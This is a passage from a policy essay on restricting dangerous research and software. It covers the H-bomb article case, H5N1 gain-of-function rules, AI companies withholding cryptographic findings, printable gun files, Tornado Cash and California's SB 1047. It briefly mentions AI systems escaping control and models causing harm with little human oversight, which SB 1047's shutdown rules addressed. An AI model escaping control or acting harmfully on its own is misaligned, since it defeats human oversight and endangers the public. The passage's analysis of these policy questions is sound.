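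The asymmetry is real, and people who want to restrict AI research rely on it too. But Warren compared how bad each mistake would be without estimating how likely it was. For the article to cause a nuclear war, a country with the necessary industry would have had to want the bomb, learn something decisive from Morland, build the weapon, and then use it or provoke another country into using one. If a remote chance of mass death were enough to justify a ban, a government could suppress a great deal of physics and biology. Warren also treated a ban as a harm that people can undo later. That is roughly true for a magazine article, but much less so for medical research, where patients may die during the delay.

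The Federation of American Scientists, whose members included half of America's Nobel laureates, urged a settlement out of court. It predicted similar conflicts over other technologies, such as recombinant DNA (the splicing of genes from different organisms). Warren offered both sides a mediation panel of two weapons scientists, two media representatives and a lawyer or retired judge. The two sides did not reach an agreement, and his order took effect.

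### How the secret came out

A researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found a government report with detailed weapon design information on the library shelves at Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory. Warren ruled in June that the government had declassified such reports by mistake and that this did not make them public. Scientists at another government laboratory complained to a senator that officials' statements in court had tacitly confirmed Morland's design, which nobody could have confirmed from open sources. The Department of Energy classified their letter, and a student newspaper in Berkeley printed it.

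Chuck Hansen, a computer programmer who collected nuclear information as a hobby, then wrote to another senator and included his own bomb design. A newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, published his letter on 16 September 1979, and the government dropped its case. *The Progressive* ran Morland's article in November and remarked in the same issue that the attempt at suppression had led to the disclosure of far more technical information than the article contained. The press report *H-Bomb Scientists Suspected of Leaks* recorded a similar worry among the government's lawyers, who told the court that some of the secret material they had filed was more sensitive than the article.

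India and North Korea have since announced hydrogen bomb tests, and nobody has publicly traced either programme to Morland's article. So the officials who predicted irreparable harm from it were probably wrong, much as later officials were about encryption. This is most likely because, as Warren said, a country needs industry and materials as well as an explanation. The same limit applies to papers on training AI, though much less to model weights.

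The case left no binding precedent because no appeals court ruled on Warren's order. No court has settled whether the government may classify a private person's ideas from the moment they are created.

### Bird flu in ferrets

The conflict over biology that the scientists had predicted came in 2011. H5N1 bird flu rarely infects people and does not spread easily between them, but it has killed about half of those with confirmed infections. With US government funding, Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin altered the virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. They wanted to know whether the wild virus might evolve the same ability and which genetic changes health agencies should watch for.

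The work was dangerous in two ways. An altered virus might escape from a laboratory, or someone might use the published method to make one deliberately. Safer laboratories make an escape less likely, but they don't stop readers from using the method.

In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended publishing the conclusions without the details needed to repeat the experiments. It hoped that health officials and qualified researchers could still get the full papers, but nobody found a practical way to decide who qualified and to share the papers only with them. Participants at a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 favoured publishing everything after a delay.

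The board reversed itself in March, after seeing revised papers that made clear the altered viruses were less deadly to ferrets than early reports had suggested. It supported Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6, and both appeared in full by the end of June. The board had given nearly opposite advice on the same experiments within four months, which suggests that even experts who have read a paper find it hard to judge its danger.

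The Dutch government had meanwhile told Fouchier that he needed an export licence to send his manuscript to the American journal *Science*. European rules on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, also covered technical information about certain viruses. Fouchier objected to asking permission to publish but applied, and the government granted the licence in April 2012. His employer, Erasmus Medical Center, then went to court to establish that it had never needed one. A Dutch court ruled in 2013 that the licence had been necessary, reading the exemption for basic scientific research narrowly. An appeals court set the ruling aside in 2015 because the hospital already had its licence, so nothing was left to decide. Karn's lawsuit over encryption and the case against *The Progressive* had also ended before a higher court settled the principle.

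### From voluntary pause to funding ban

In January 2012 the leading H5N1 researchers agreed to stop this kind of experiment for 60 days so that governments and the public could discuss it. The pause lasted about a year. Yandell reported in *Regulating Dangerous Research* that the US government issued new rules for such work the month after the researchers resumed. They could stop without a law because the field was small and everybody knew everybody else. It also helped that the two controversial studies were already finished, so the researchers who paused did not lose the chance to finish them first.

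The government imposed the next pause in 2014, after safety failures involving anthrax, flu and forgotten vials of smallpox at federal laboratories. It suspended funding for gain-of-function research on influenza and on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* describes gain-of-function research as altering infectious agents in ways that make them spread more easily, cause more disease or infect new hosts, in order to predict how viruses evolve and to develop vaccines and other countermeasures. In December 2017, officials replaced the pause with case-by-case review.

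The effects of these pauses on research are poorly measured. The 2014 order initially stopped about 20 projects, and officials later let roughly half of them continue. Fouchier and Kawaoka did not get approval for new experiments of the disputed kind until 2018. These figures don't show what the stopped work would have found or whether stopping it prevented an accident.

Estimates of the danger differ even more. Marc Lipsitch and Tom Inglesby calculated in 2014 that each year of such work in one laboratory carried a chance of between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 of starting a pandemic. Fouchier replied in 2015 that, given his laboratory's precautions, such an accident would happen less than once in billions of years. They disagreed this widely about a known family of viruses, with records of past laboratory infections to draw on. No such records exist for accidents with superintelligence, so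 if a rule could take effect only once experts agreed on the probability, it probably never would.

The rules have since changed twice. In 2024 the White House extended special review to more experiments, though the policy was narrower than an earlier proposal, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). In May 2025 President Trump ordered a stricter replacement and suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until it was ready. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reported experts' complaints that the order was so vague it could stop low-risk studies with high potential benefits. The order's deadlines passed without a new policy, and Reason (2025) found signs that the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, was still paying for risky work on viruses.

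The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came out in July. NIH's accompanying statement, *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), called it the first explicit prohibition of dangerous gain-of-function research. The policy bars federal money for work that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, such as making an agent spread more easily, if the result could seriously harm society. An independent board reviews borderline proposals. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

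Earlier US rules relied on a list of pathogens, whereas this policy is based on what an experiment might produce. That lets it cover unfamiliar organisms, which a list would miss, but a list is easier to follow because researchers don't have to predict their results before they start. AI rules involve the same choice. A limit on computing power is easy to check but may miss a dangerous model trained with little of it, while a limit on dangerous capabilities requires forecasting what a model will be able to do.

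The wording has worried even some people who wanted tighter rules. Lipsitch, quoted in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, thought agencies could apply the policy in ways ranging from "too permissive to too restrictive". The American Society for Microbiology (ASM 2026) argued that shutting down everything the policy's broad definitions cover would weaken the response to future outbreaks.

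The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson takes the opposite view. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026), he welcomed a policy that rules out experiments like the 2011 ferret studies. In a later essay, *Headwinds and harm* (2026), he challenged defenders of dangerous gain-of-function research to name one diagnostic test, drug or vaccine it had helped to develop. The challenge is fair, because the field asked for public money on the promise of such benefits. But the lack of an example is weaker evidence than it looks, because governments have restricted this research for much of the time since 2012.

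Cobb (2026) pointed out in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that work NIH suspended in June 2025 stays suspended until agencies finish their guidance and set up the new reviews. The policy gives agencies 120 days for the guidance in one passage and 180 in another, so the deadline falls between mid-November 2026 and mid-January 2027. The suspension, which the president ordered as a temporary step, has therefore lasted more than a year and a half.

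### Whether there is a right to do research

The 2026 policy avoids the hardest constitutional question because it mostly controls spending, and declining to pay for an experiment does not forbid it. The US Government acknowledged in a footnote that stopping all such research, including privately funded work, would require new legislation. For now, it strongly encourages institutions without federal funding to adopt equivalent oversight, and warns that failing to do so may count against them if they later apply for that funding.

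A right to publish findings does not obviously include a right to obtain them. The First Amendment protects a journalist who prints a leaked document but not one who burgles an office to get it. Running an experiment is also a physical act, and governments already regulate many experiments.

The legal scholar John Robertson argued for a right to do research, separate from the right to publish, in *The Scientist's Right to Research* (1977), written during the dispute over recombinant DNA. He argued that protecting publication means little if the government can stop the research. In his view, the state may regulate how scientists work to protect health and safety, but may not ban an experiment merely because it dislikes what people might learn. The US Supreme Court has never recognised such a right. Germany's constitution and the European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights both declare scientific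 research free, but the Charter did not stop the Dutch government from requiring a licence for Fouchier's paper.

Robertson's distinction is useful even where no court enforces it, because it separates two reasons for restricting AI research. A government might limit a training run because the resulting model could itself do damage, for instance by breaking into computers during testing. This limit is like a rule on handling a live virus. A government might also forbid work on better training algorithms because somebody could later misuse the findings. This ban is closer to the case against Morland, and it should require much stronger evidence because it stops people from learning things that are harmless in themselves.

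The strictest American rules on dangerous biology also place few limits on software. The 2026 policy does not prohibit purely computational research, even when scientists use it to design new biological agents, unless foreign institutions or people of concern take part. It applies once a proposal includes plans to make the agent. The White House has told officials to monitor work that combines AI with biology, so this may change. For now, the policy mainly restricts laboratory work, as defenders of the freedom to write software would want.

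### When publication helps attackers more than defenders

Whether to publish a dangerous finding depends partly on whether publication would help people who want to misuse a technology more than it would help people who want to prevent misuse. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), AI governance researchers Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe set out several factors that determine which group gains more. They wrote the paper after OpenAI's staged release of the GPT-2 language model started an argument about openness in AI.

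The first factor is whether attackers would get the knowledge without publication, by discovering it themselves or some other way. If they would, secrecy mainly keeps defenders ignorant. The second is how well attackers and defenders can each understand and apply what they read. For defenders, it also matters how many more people would look for a solution if they knew of the problem, whether an effective solution exists, and how hard it is to distribute it to everyone who needs it.

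Two teams had reached similar H5N1 results at about the same time, so other expert virologists could probably have reached them without the full papers. A terrorist group could not easily have done so. A detailed method would have saved such a group real effort, although it would still have needed a good laboratory and people with the right skills. Publishing the full papers therefore helped a small number of possible attackers, mainly those with some expertise but not enough to work the method out alone.

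Publishing the papers also helped defenders. Laboratories that monitor bird flu could check samples for the changes the papers described, and other scientists could look for weaknesses in the virus. But the human immune system can't be patched like software. A vaccine takes months to make and then has to reach billions of people. In the 2009 flu pandemic, large supplies of vaccine arrived in the United States only after the autumn wave had peaked.

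Sharing the details with a few hundred laboratories would have provided most of the defensive benefit without most of the danger, which came from publishing them to everybody. The advisory board's first recommendation was therefore sound in principle, but it failed because nobody could organise the limited sharing it relied on. A government that wants AI researchers to withhold dangerous methods would need to build a system for limited sharing before a dangerous paper arrives.

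Shevlane and Dafoe mainly warned that AI researchers had borrowed their habits from computer security, where disclosure often favours defenders. A company that learns of a flaw in its software can often write a patch quickly and send it to millions of machines. Some misuses of AI instead exploit people and institutions, which nobody can update overnight. They argued that whether disclosure helps defenders more than attackers varies from one finding to another, so computer security's experience cannot settle the question for all of AI. They did not conclude that AI research should be secret.

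Their framework covers only deliberate misuse. It leaves out laboratory accidents, AI systems that escape control, and the ordinary scientific value of a paper. A researcher can use it to help decide whether to publish, but not to judge whether the research should have been done.

### The cryptography findings of December 2026

Cryptographers have tried withholding research before. In the late 1970s, an NSA employee warned a professional society that publishing encryption research might break export law. After an outcry, the agency and academics agreed that researchers could voluntarily send papers to the NSA before publication. The system worked for about a decade, then failed as the field grew and civilian uses multiplied.

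On 5 December 2026 two AI companies voluntarily withheld such findings. OpenAI and Anthropic announced in a joint statement that each company, during tests of unreleased models, had independently discovered flaws in some of the cryptographic methods that secure internet traffic. The flaws are mathematical, and the newer post-quantum standards, which the US government adopted to resist future quantum computers, do not share them. The companies reported the findings to the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the results and are not publishing their methods or the exact timeline of the discoveries.

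Shevlane and Dafoe's factors mostly support this decision. Organisations can solve the problem by switching to the post-quantum standards, but replacing cryptography takes far longer than installing an ordinary patch. Both companies had expected their own switch to take several years and now plan to finish in the first half of 2027. Publishing the methods today would help attackers immediately, while defenders can start switching without knowing them. ČT24's *OpenAI a Anthropic zrychlí zavádění pojistek před zneužitím svých systémů AI* reported that, earlier that week, the NSA had urged the owners, operators and suppliers of national security systems to speed up the change.

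The problem with this secrecy is that it may not last. Two companies found such weaknesses independently, so a third developer with a strong model may well find them too. OpenAI and Anthropic noted that laboratories outside the United States are also doing research, and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate work will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. Both are using secrecy to gain time to repair systems, as Szilard's colleagues used it to gain time in 1940, and neither has proposed to stop looking for weaknesses.

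The arrangement also leaves everyone else dependent on a few people's judgement. Outside cryptographers cannot check the methods, and a bank or hospital has to take the companies' word that there is no immediate threat. The companies are also strengthening safeguards so that their commercial models will not help anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. That may stop criminals, but it may also stop an academic who wants to test whether a standard is safe. No law requires these limits, so a researcher whom a model refuses has no licence to apply for or court to appeal to.

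## Printable gun files, crypto mixers and the exception for harmful software

Most defenders of the freedom to publish software accept an exception for software meant as a weapon. No general American law defines that exception, so legislatures, officials and courts have worked it out one technology at a time. The longest fight has been over files for printing guns. A later fight began over a program that hides the path of cryptocurrency payments and shifted to the people who ran it.

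### Files that print a gun

A 3D printer follows a computer file to build a solid object, usually out of plastic. In 2012 Defense Distributed, a Texas gun-rights group led by Cody Wilson, began posting free files for gun parts. It later added the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol. Another file was for the lower receiver of an AR-15 rifle. Federal law treats only that part of the rifle as a firearm, so someone who makes it at home can usually buy the other parts anonymously and assemble a rifle that police cannot trace.

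On 8 May 2013 the State Department told Defense Distributed to remove the files. As it had with encryption, it argued that the files might be technical data about weapons on the Munitions List and that posting them online counted as exporting them. By then people had downloaded the files hundreds of thousands of times. The group took them down and asked for permission to publish. After about two years the government refused permission for most of the files, and the group sued. Americans could lawfully make these guns for themselves and share the files with one another, so the case was about whether the rest of the world could download them.

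In the Fifth Circuit's *Defense Distributed v. United States Department of State* (2016), two of three judges left the restriction in place while the lawsuit continued. They did not decide whether the files were speech. Like Judge Warren in the hydrogen bomb case, they compared the two mistakes they might make. Wrongly keeping the restriction would violate the group's rights for a time, while wrongly lifting it would leave new files online forever. As evidence, they noted that the original files were still on The Pirate Bay, a file-sharing site. This shows that nobody can recall a published file, but also that the order had achieved little for the files it was first aimed at. Judge Edith Jones dissented, objecting that the group had already lost more than three years and that the department had never acted against an internet posting in nearly forty years of munitions export controls.

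The government then reversed its position. It settled the case on 29 June 2018 and agreed to unlimited distribution online, according to the Washington State Attorney General's Office. Washington State persuaded a court to block the release the day before it was due. Control over the files passed to the Commerce Department in May 2021, when a Ninth Circuit ruling took effect (Federal Register, 2021). Commerce's rule applies to gun-making software that someone posts online in a format "ready for insertion" into a 3D printer or a computer-controlled machine tool (electronic Code of Federal Regulations). The rule therefore depends on how little work it takes to turn the file into a gun, which is also how officials had distinguished Phil Karn's disk of encryption code from the book.

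### New Jersey's ban and the Third Circuit's test

In July 2018, without waiting for the federal government, New Jersey's attorney general threatened to sue Defense Distributed, which took its files offline and mailed them to customers on USB drives instead. In November the legislature made it a crime to give people in the state digital instructions "that may be used to program a three-dimensional printer" to make a gun or gun part, unless they are registered or licensed gun manufacturers. The group challenged the law as censorship. A trial judge dismissed the case, and on 12 February 2026 a three-judge panel of the Third Circuit appeals court unanimously upheld the dismissal in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026).

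The judges separated two questions that the slogan "code is speech" runs together. One is whether the First Amendment covers a piece of code at all, and the other is whether it protects that code against a particular law. They held that code can be covered but that courts may not assume it is, because code is inherently functional. Anyone who claims protection must show that "the particular use of the code burdened by a regulation" conveys ideas, and does so in a way that brings free-speech law into play. Code that only performs a function, with "no expressive purpose, use, or intent", falls outside the First Amendment. To decide, a court looks at the facts of each case:

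- the technical nature of the code, such as whether it is source code or object code
- how people use it in context, including how its writer or user interacts with it
- who is communicating through the code, and whether the recipient is a person or a machine
- whether the code operates to perform a function, express an idea or do some of both
- what the code communicates, if anything

Defense Distributed lost because its complaint was too vague. It listed file formats and asserted that every file had technical, scientific, artistic and political value, but did not explain what each file did or what ideas it conveyed. The trial judge had invited the group to add those details, and it declined. So the Third Circuit did not decide whether gun files are speech, or whether New Jersey's law would survive if they are. The gun-control lawyers at Everytown Law announced that the court had found no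 constitutional barrier to regulating such files, but the ruling did not go that far. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) argues that technology companies' odds have improved, since another appeals court has accepted that code can be speech.

The judges wrote that laws against distributing destructive viruses or ransomware do not automatically violate the Constitution. They also compared code to aeronautical charts, which courts have treated as products, like a compass, because pilots rely on them instead of reading them for ideas. On this view, model weights seem closer to a chart than to a book, unlike training code that a researcher publishes to explain a method.

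Blackman and Flores (2026), in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, asked the Supreme Court on the group's behalf to reject the test. They argued that courts should first accept code as speech and consider what it does only when weighing the government's reasons for a restriction, as the Sixth Circuit did in *Junger*. The order matters because a court that does not accept the code as speech never scrutinises those reasons. They also stressed that the files do not run by themselves, and that making a gun takes other software, a machine, materials and human judgement. The docket of the U.S. Supreme Court's *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026) lists New Jersey's opposition on 25 November 2026, and the justices have yet to decide whether to take the case.

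Meanwhile, printing a gun has become much easier. In 2016 the Fifth Circuit majority wrote that the ability to make untraceable guns with almost no skill was not yet widespread. In Reason's *3D-Printed Guns Are Getting Good* (2026), a journalist described assembling a Glock-like pistol in little more than half an hour, with an expert's help, from metal parts bought online and a printed frame that used about $6 of plastic. The restrictions may have slowed this progress, but they did not prevent it. Police reported finding a partly 3D-printed pistol on the man they arrested over the December 2024 killing of a health insurance executive.

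### Tornado Cash

Every payment on the Ethereum cryptocurrency network is public, so anyone who knows which account is yours can follow your money. Tornado Cash, which appeared in 2019, hides the link between the account that sends money and the one that receives it. A user pays a standard sum into a shared pool and keeps a secret code. Later the user withdraws the same sum to a new account, using the code to prove mathematically that one of the deposits was theirs without revealing which. Smart contracts, which are programs stored on the network, do this automatically. In 2020 the developers gave up their power to change the contracts that held the pools, so nobody can alter them or switch them off.

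Some people had honest reasons to use Tornado Cash. Vitalik Buterin, Ethereum's co-founder, said he had used it to donate to Ukraine. But North Korean hackers used it to hide stolen money, and in August 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned it. That barred Americans from using its contracts, whatever their reasons.

As Crypto Valley Journal recounts, the Fifth Circuit ruled in November 2024 that the Treasury had exceeded its authority by imposing the sanctions. The law allowed the Treasury to block only "property", and the court held that unchangeable contracts are not property because nobody owns them or can stop anyone else from using them. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025. The ruling rested on the wording of a statute, which Congress could amend, and not on free speech.

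Prosecutors took a different approach in the criminal case against Roman Storm, one of the developers. In 2023 they charged him with three conspiracies, to launder money, to run an unlicensed money transmitting business and to violate sanctions (Mayer Brown, 2025). They alleged that Storm and his partners ran a business around the contracts, including the website that customers used, and kept it going when they knew thieves were laundering money through it. They did not claim that writing the contracts was itself a crime. On the sanctions charge, they alleged that Storm carried on after the Treasury's listing, according to Protos' *DOJ seeks October retrial for Tornado Cash dev Roman Storm*. Before the trial, they dropped the claim that he had failed to register the business but kept the claim that he conspired to transmit money he knew came from crime.

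In August 2025 a jury convicted Storm on the money transmitting charge but could not agree on the other two, as DL News' *Roman Storm defends Tornado Cash operation as judge weighs acquittal* reported. The conviction carries up to five years in prison, and Storm asked the judge to set it aside. At a hearing in April 2026, his lawyers said he had done lawful work on software that never took custody of users' money, while prosecutors said he had profited from laundering, according to The Defiant's *Tornado Cash Developer Roman Storm Awaits Judge's Ruling on Acquittal Bid*. In August 2026 the judge had still not ruled on his request and postponed the retrial on the two undecided charges to 26 April 2027, The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026) reported.

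The DeFi Education Fund, a cryptocurrency advocacy group, warned the court that upholding the conviction would let the government prosecute any developer whose code other people later misuse. That is an overstatement, since someone who only publishes a program doesn't run a website for it and may never learn who uses it. But the worry has some basis. Protos' *Judge can’t decide if Roman Storm should be acquitted* reported that a prosecutor at the April hearing implied that people whose money had merely mixed with criminal funds might be liable too. A Dutch court had also gone further than the American jury, sentencing another Tornado Cash developer, Alexey Pertsev, to more than five years in prison in May 2024. It reasoned that the developers were responsible for what their automatic system did and had built in no real barriers to laundering. In February 2026, members of both parties in Congress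 introduced a bill to protect developers from prosecution over their code.

### Four ways to draw the line

Legislators, judges and critics have used four tests to decide when software counts as harmful: the author's purpose, the software's main use, how easily someone can use it to cause harm, and whether the developer knows of actual misuse.

The purpose test is the most familiar. *Corley*, the DVD case, applied a copyright law that bans tools designed primarily to get around copy protection. The Budapest Convention, a 2001 treaty on computer crime, calls on its members to outlaw programs designed primarily for committing such crimes, but exempts authorised security testing. Bearing Arms (2026), a gun-rights site, used the same idea to defend gun files, arguing that people design malware to be malicious, whereas a gun can do good or harm depending on who holds it. But a court has to infer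 purpose, and authors can disguise it. The test also excuses a developer who meant no harm but was reckless.

Judging software by its main use avoids guessing at motives. In 1984 the Supreme Court refused to hold Sony liable for copyright infringement by owners of its video recorders, because the machines had substantial lawful uses. This test would probably favour the developers of Tornado Cash. When the Treasury imposed sanctions, the analysis firm Elliptic had traced at least $1.5 billion of criminal money through the mixer, out of about $7 billion in total. But nobody can measure how people use a file after they download it. Counting uses also gives each one equal weight, even though one use in a million might kill thousands of people.

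Commerce's "ready for insertion" rule depends on how easily a file can be used to cause harm. New Jersey's statute similarly covers a file that can program a printer to make a gun "irrespective of any other uses it may have", in the Third Circuit's words. This kind of test is fairer to publishers than a test of motive because an engineer can check it. But the result changes as tools improve, since a file that only a skilled machinist can use may require only a cheap printer a decade later.

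Prosecutors set out to prove that Storm knew his software was being misused. A test based on knowledge lets people write and publish general-purpose tools while holding them responsible for helping particular criminals. To do that, the test must require more than knowing that some unidentified user will probably do wrong, because every telephone company and web browser developer knows that. It also works best where the developer still controls something, such as a website or a customer account, and can act on what they learn.

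The table shows how each test applies to a program written to attack computers, a model trained to design viruses or other pathogens, and a general model that can help with both as a side effect of its training.

| Test | Attack program | Pathogen-design model | General model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author's purpose | Harmful for ransomware, but not for an authorised testing tool | Usually medical or scientific | No weapons purpose |
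| Main use | Criminal for ransomware, disputed for testing tools | Research | Overwhelmingly ordinary work |
| Ease of harm | High, since a user can run it at once | Limited by the laboratory work that follows | Varies with the model's ability, the safeguards and the type of harm |
| Knowledge of misuse | Clear if the author sells to criminals | Needs evidence of a particular misuser | Possible for a company that runs the model, rare for one that released the weights |

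Security teams use attack programs such as Metasploit to break into their employers' systems and find weak points, but criminals use them too. A rule based only on how easily a program can cause harm would ban them and leave defenders worse off. Ransomware fails every test, but the purpose test and the exemption for authorised testing keep programs like Metasploit legal.

The tests give a more worrying result for the pathogen model. In 2025 scientists at the Arc Institute and Stanford University used a model trained on genetic sequences to design working viruses that infect bacteria, partly in the hope of treating infections that antibiotics no longer cure. Its developers had left viruses that infect people and other animals out of the training data. If someone put them back to study vaccines, that person would have a medical purpose and the main use would still be research. A user would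 also need to order DNA and grow a virus in a laboratory, so the file would be far from ready for insertion. The model could therefore pass all four tests, even though its worst misuse might kill far more people than any printed gun. None of the tests measures how severe the harm could be, presumably because the people who devised them were dealing with pistols, pirated films and stolen money.

### Whether a general model counts as a weapon

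People who want the exception to cover general models can start from this gap. A developer's intention to build a helpful assistant does not reduce the harm to victims of an attack. New Jersey's statute applies regardless of why someone made a gun file. Governments already regulate some ordinary products for what they can do. Many countries, for example, control the sale of ammonium nitrate, a fertiliser, because it can also be made into bombs. Leading AI developers test their models for dangerous biological and hacking abilities before release, so they can hardly claim not to know about the risks. If a model can write a working attack program on request, publishing the model may help a criminal more than publishing one such program would, because the criminal can ask for a new version whenever a defender blocks the old one.

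The opposing argument is that the exception is tolerable only because it is small. The Third Circuit found New Jersey's law clear enough partly because it leaves out the vast majority of code and file formats. A law against any model that "may be used" to help make a weapon would have no such limit, because any model that can explain chemistry can explain some dangerous chemistry. Banning a general model would also stop people using it for translation, medical questions, programming and everything else, whereas banning a gun file removes one way of making a gun. The fertiliser comparison supports controls on some buyers and large purchases more than a ban on the product.

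The opposing argument is better on what the exception means. A general model has no weapons purpose and its main use is harmless, so a definition of "weapon" broad enough to include it would also include computers and chemistry textbooks. The model may still be unsafe to release. But a government that wants to restrict it needs evidence of how severe and likely a particular harm is, and of how much the model adds to what people can already do without it. Calling the model a weapon would let officials skip that evidence. Mark and Scher's examples of approval before release are aircraft, medicines and nuclear reactors, which governments inspect because they can kill people, without treating them as weapons.

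General models can still differ in how easy they make it to cause harm. A model that gives a beginner a complete, working attack is closer to a printable gun than one that gives an expert a few useful hints. If someone retrains a general model to write ransomware, the new version has a harmful purpose that the original lacked, so the ordinary exception applies to the new version without restricting the original.

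A rule based only on knowledge and control would be stricter with companies that keep the power to intervene against misuse, which would give them a reason to surrender that power. A company that runs its model on its own computers can see some of what customers do and close their accounts, so it resembles Storm with his website. Once a company releases the weights, it cannot see who uses them or take them back, which puts it in the position of the programmers who wrote the unchangeable contracts. Legislators could avoid creating this incentive by judging the decision to release weights on what the developer knew at the time, including its own test results, since release is the last moment when it can prevent misuse.

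All four tests also can only be applied to a finished program. Someone looking for a better way to train general models has no file that is ready to cause harm and no users to watch, and is trying to make models more capable at everything. The exception for harmful software can cover a particular model, or a person who knowingly helps criminals use it, but it gives a government no grounds for stopping the research that comes before the model.

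## California's SB 1047 and the fear of over-regulating the tech industry

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, a bill requiring companies to take precautions against catastrophe before training the largest AI models. Although the bill did not call those models weapons or require a licence to build them, most of the AI industry opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. Opponents of later AI laws have reused many of the arguments against SB 1047.

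### What the bill required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have applied to a model only if its training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and the computing power cost more than $100 million. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the operations threshold, but the dollar threshold would have risen only with inflation.

Before training began, the developer had to protect the model against theft, make sure it could shut the model down, and publish a safety protocol, leaving out trade secrets and anything that would endanger the public. The protocol had to describe how it would test for dangerous abilities and when it would shut the model down.

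The bill's main requirement was that developers take reasonable care, the standard courts apply in ordinary negligence cases, to avoid producing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of a "critical harm". That meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Critical harms also included damage on that scale from a model acting with little human oversight, if the same act by a person would be a crime, and other harms of similar gravity. Harm from information did not count if an ordinary person could reasonably find the information elsewhere. Developers would therefore have been responsible only for the marginal risk, the danger their models added to what people could already do.

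Under SB 1047, a company would not have needed permission to train a model, and could have kept training and testing one that turned out to be dangerous. But it could not have released the model or used it for any other purpose while the risk remained unreasonable. The limit on use would matter more now than in 2024, because AI companies use their existing models to help develop the next ones, which is neither training nor testing the existing model.

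The bill also dealt with fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on new data. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, became the developer of a new covered model and took on all the duties. Below that level, the original developer had to take reasonable care over modified copies. Because of imperfect drafting, the literal definition of a modified copy left out fine-tuning that cost less than $10 million, although the bill required developers to assess the risks of every kind of modification.

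The attorney general could have sued a developer whose violation caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation and 30% for later ones. The attorney general could also have asked a court for an order before any harm occurred. Developers would have had to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026, report safety incidents within 72 hours and let employees take their concerns to the state. Cloud companies would have had to identify customers who used enough computing power to train a covered model.

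### Supporters and opponents

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited AI researchers, supported the bill. *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) called it the "bare minimum for effective regulation". Anthropic (2024) had asked for changes and got many of them. It told Newsom that the bill's benefits now probably outweighed its costs, though it was not certain. It thought AI might make serious misuse possible in as little as one to three years.

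OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill, and ThePrint reported that Google and Meta had written to Wiener with concerns. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce called the bill premature and said it duplicated federal work (*U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047*, 2024). Eight members of Congress urged Newsom to veto it, and Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, called it "well-intentioned but ill informed", according to Fortune (2024).

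Legislators amended the bill heavily that August. They dropped a proposed regulator called the Frontier Model Division, removed criminal penalties for perjury and added the $10 million floor for fine-tuning. Several well-known criticisms therefore apply to earlier drafts. The Senate passed the final version 29 to 9, according to *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office.

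### A technology or its uses

Andrew Ng, the AI researcher who had defended open source in 2023, argued in TIME that legislators should regulate applications of AI rather than the technology itself. He compared AI to an electric motor, which can power a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. The manufacturer cannot guarantee that nobody will use the motor in a bomb. Ng thought it made more sense to regulate the blender than the motor.

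The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) added that making biological weapons and launching large cyberattacks are already crimes. It also wrote that American technology companies had always been free to research, develop and publish before a product reached the public, and that SB 1047 would end that freedom. The firm was largely correct, because the bill's duties began before training, even for a model the company never meant to sell. This departed from the norm that people may build software without first meeting government requirements.

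In *The misguided backlash against California's SB-1047*, Marcus compared AI with explosives, which also have good and bad uses but which nobody may make and sell without restriction. Explosives are a better comparison than motors for a model that could help someone kill thousands of people. A motor gives a bomb builder little that he could not get elsewhere, and the bill already excluded help of that kind. Punishing the user also does little to stop an attacker who expects to die or lives beyond the reach of American courts. If a model does the damage by itself, there may be no user to punish.

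Lofgren and Eshoo (2024), two Democratic members of Congress from California, considered the evidence too thin for a law as restrictive as SB 1047. For biological and chemical weapons, they proposed narrower federal rules on the physical tools an attacker would need. For biology this is a strong alternative, since controls on ordering DNA would not restrict AI research. But such controls cannot stop a cyberattack, which needs no laboratory. Lofgren and Eshoo also called the misuse that concerned Wiener speculative. In 2026, unreleased models found weaknesses in internet cryptography. This is not evidence of an attack, but it shows what models can do and makes the danger from hacking harder to dismiss.

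### Answering for what strangers do with an open model

In a commentary for *Fortune*, the computer scientist Li (2024) warned that the shutdown requirement was a "kill switch" that would devastate open-source development, because programmers would hesitate to build on a model that somebody could delete. The AI Alliance had made a similar complaint about an earlier draft of the bill in *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047*.

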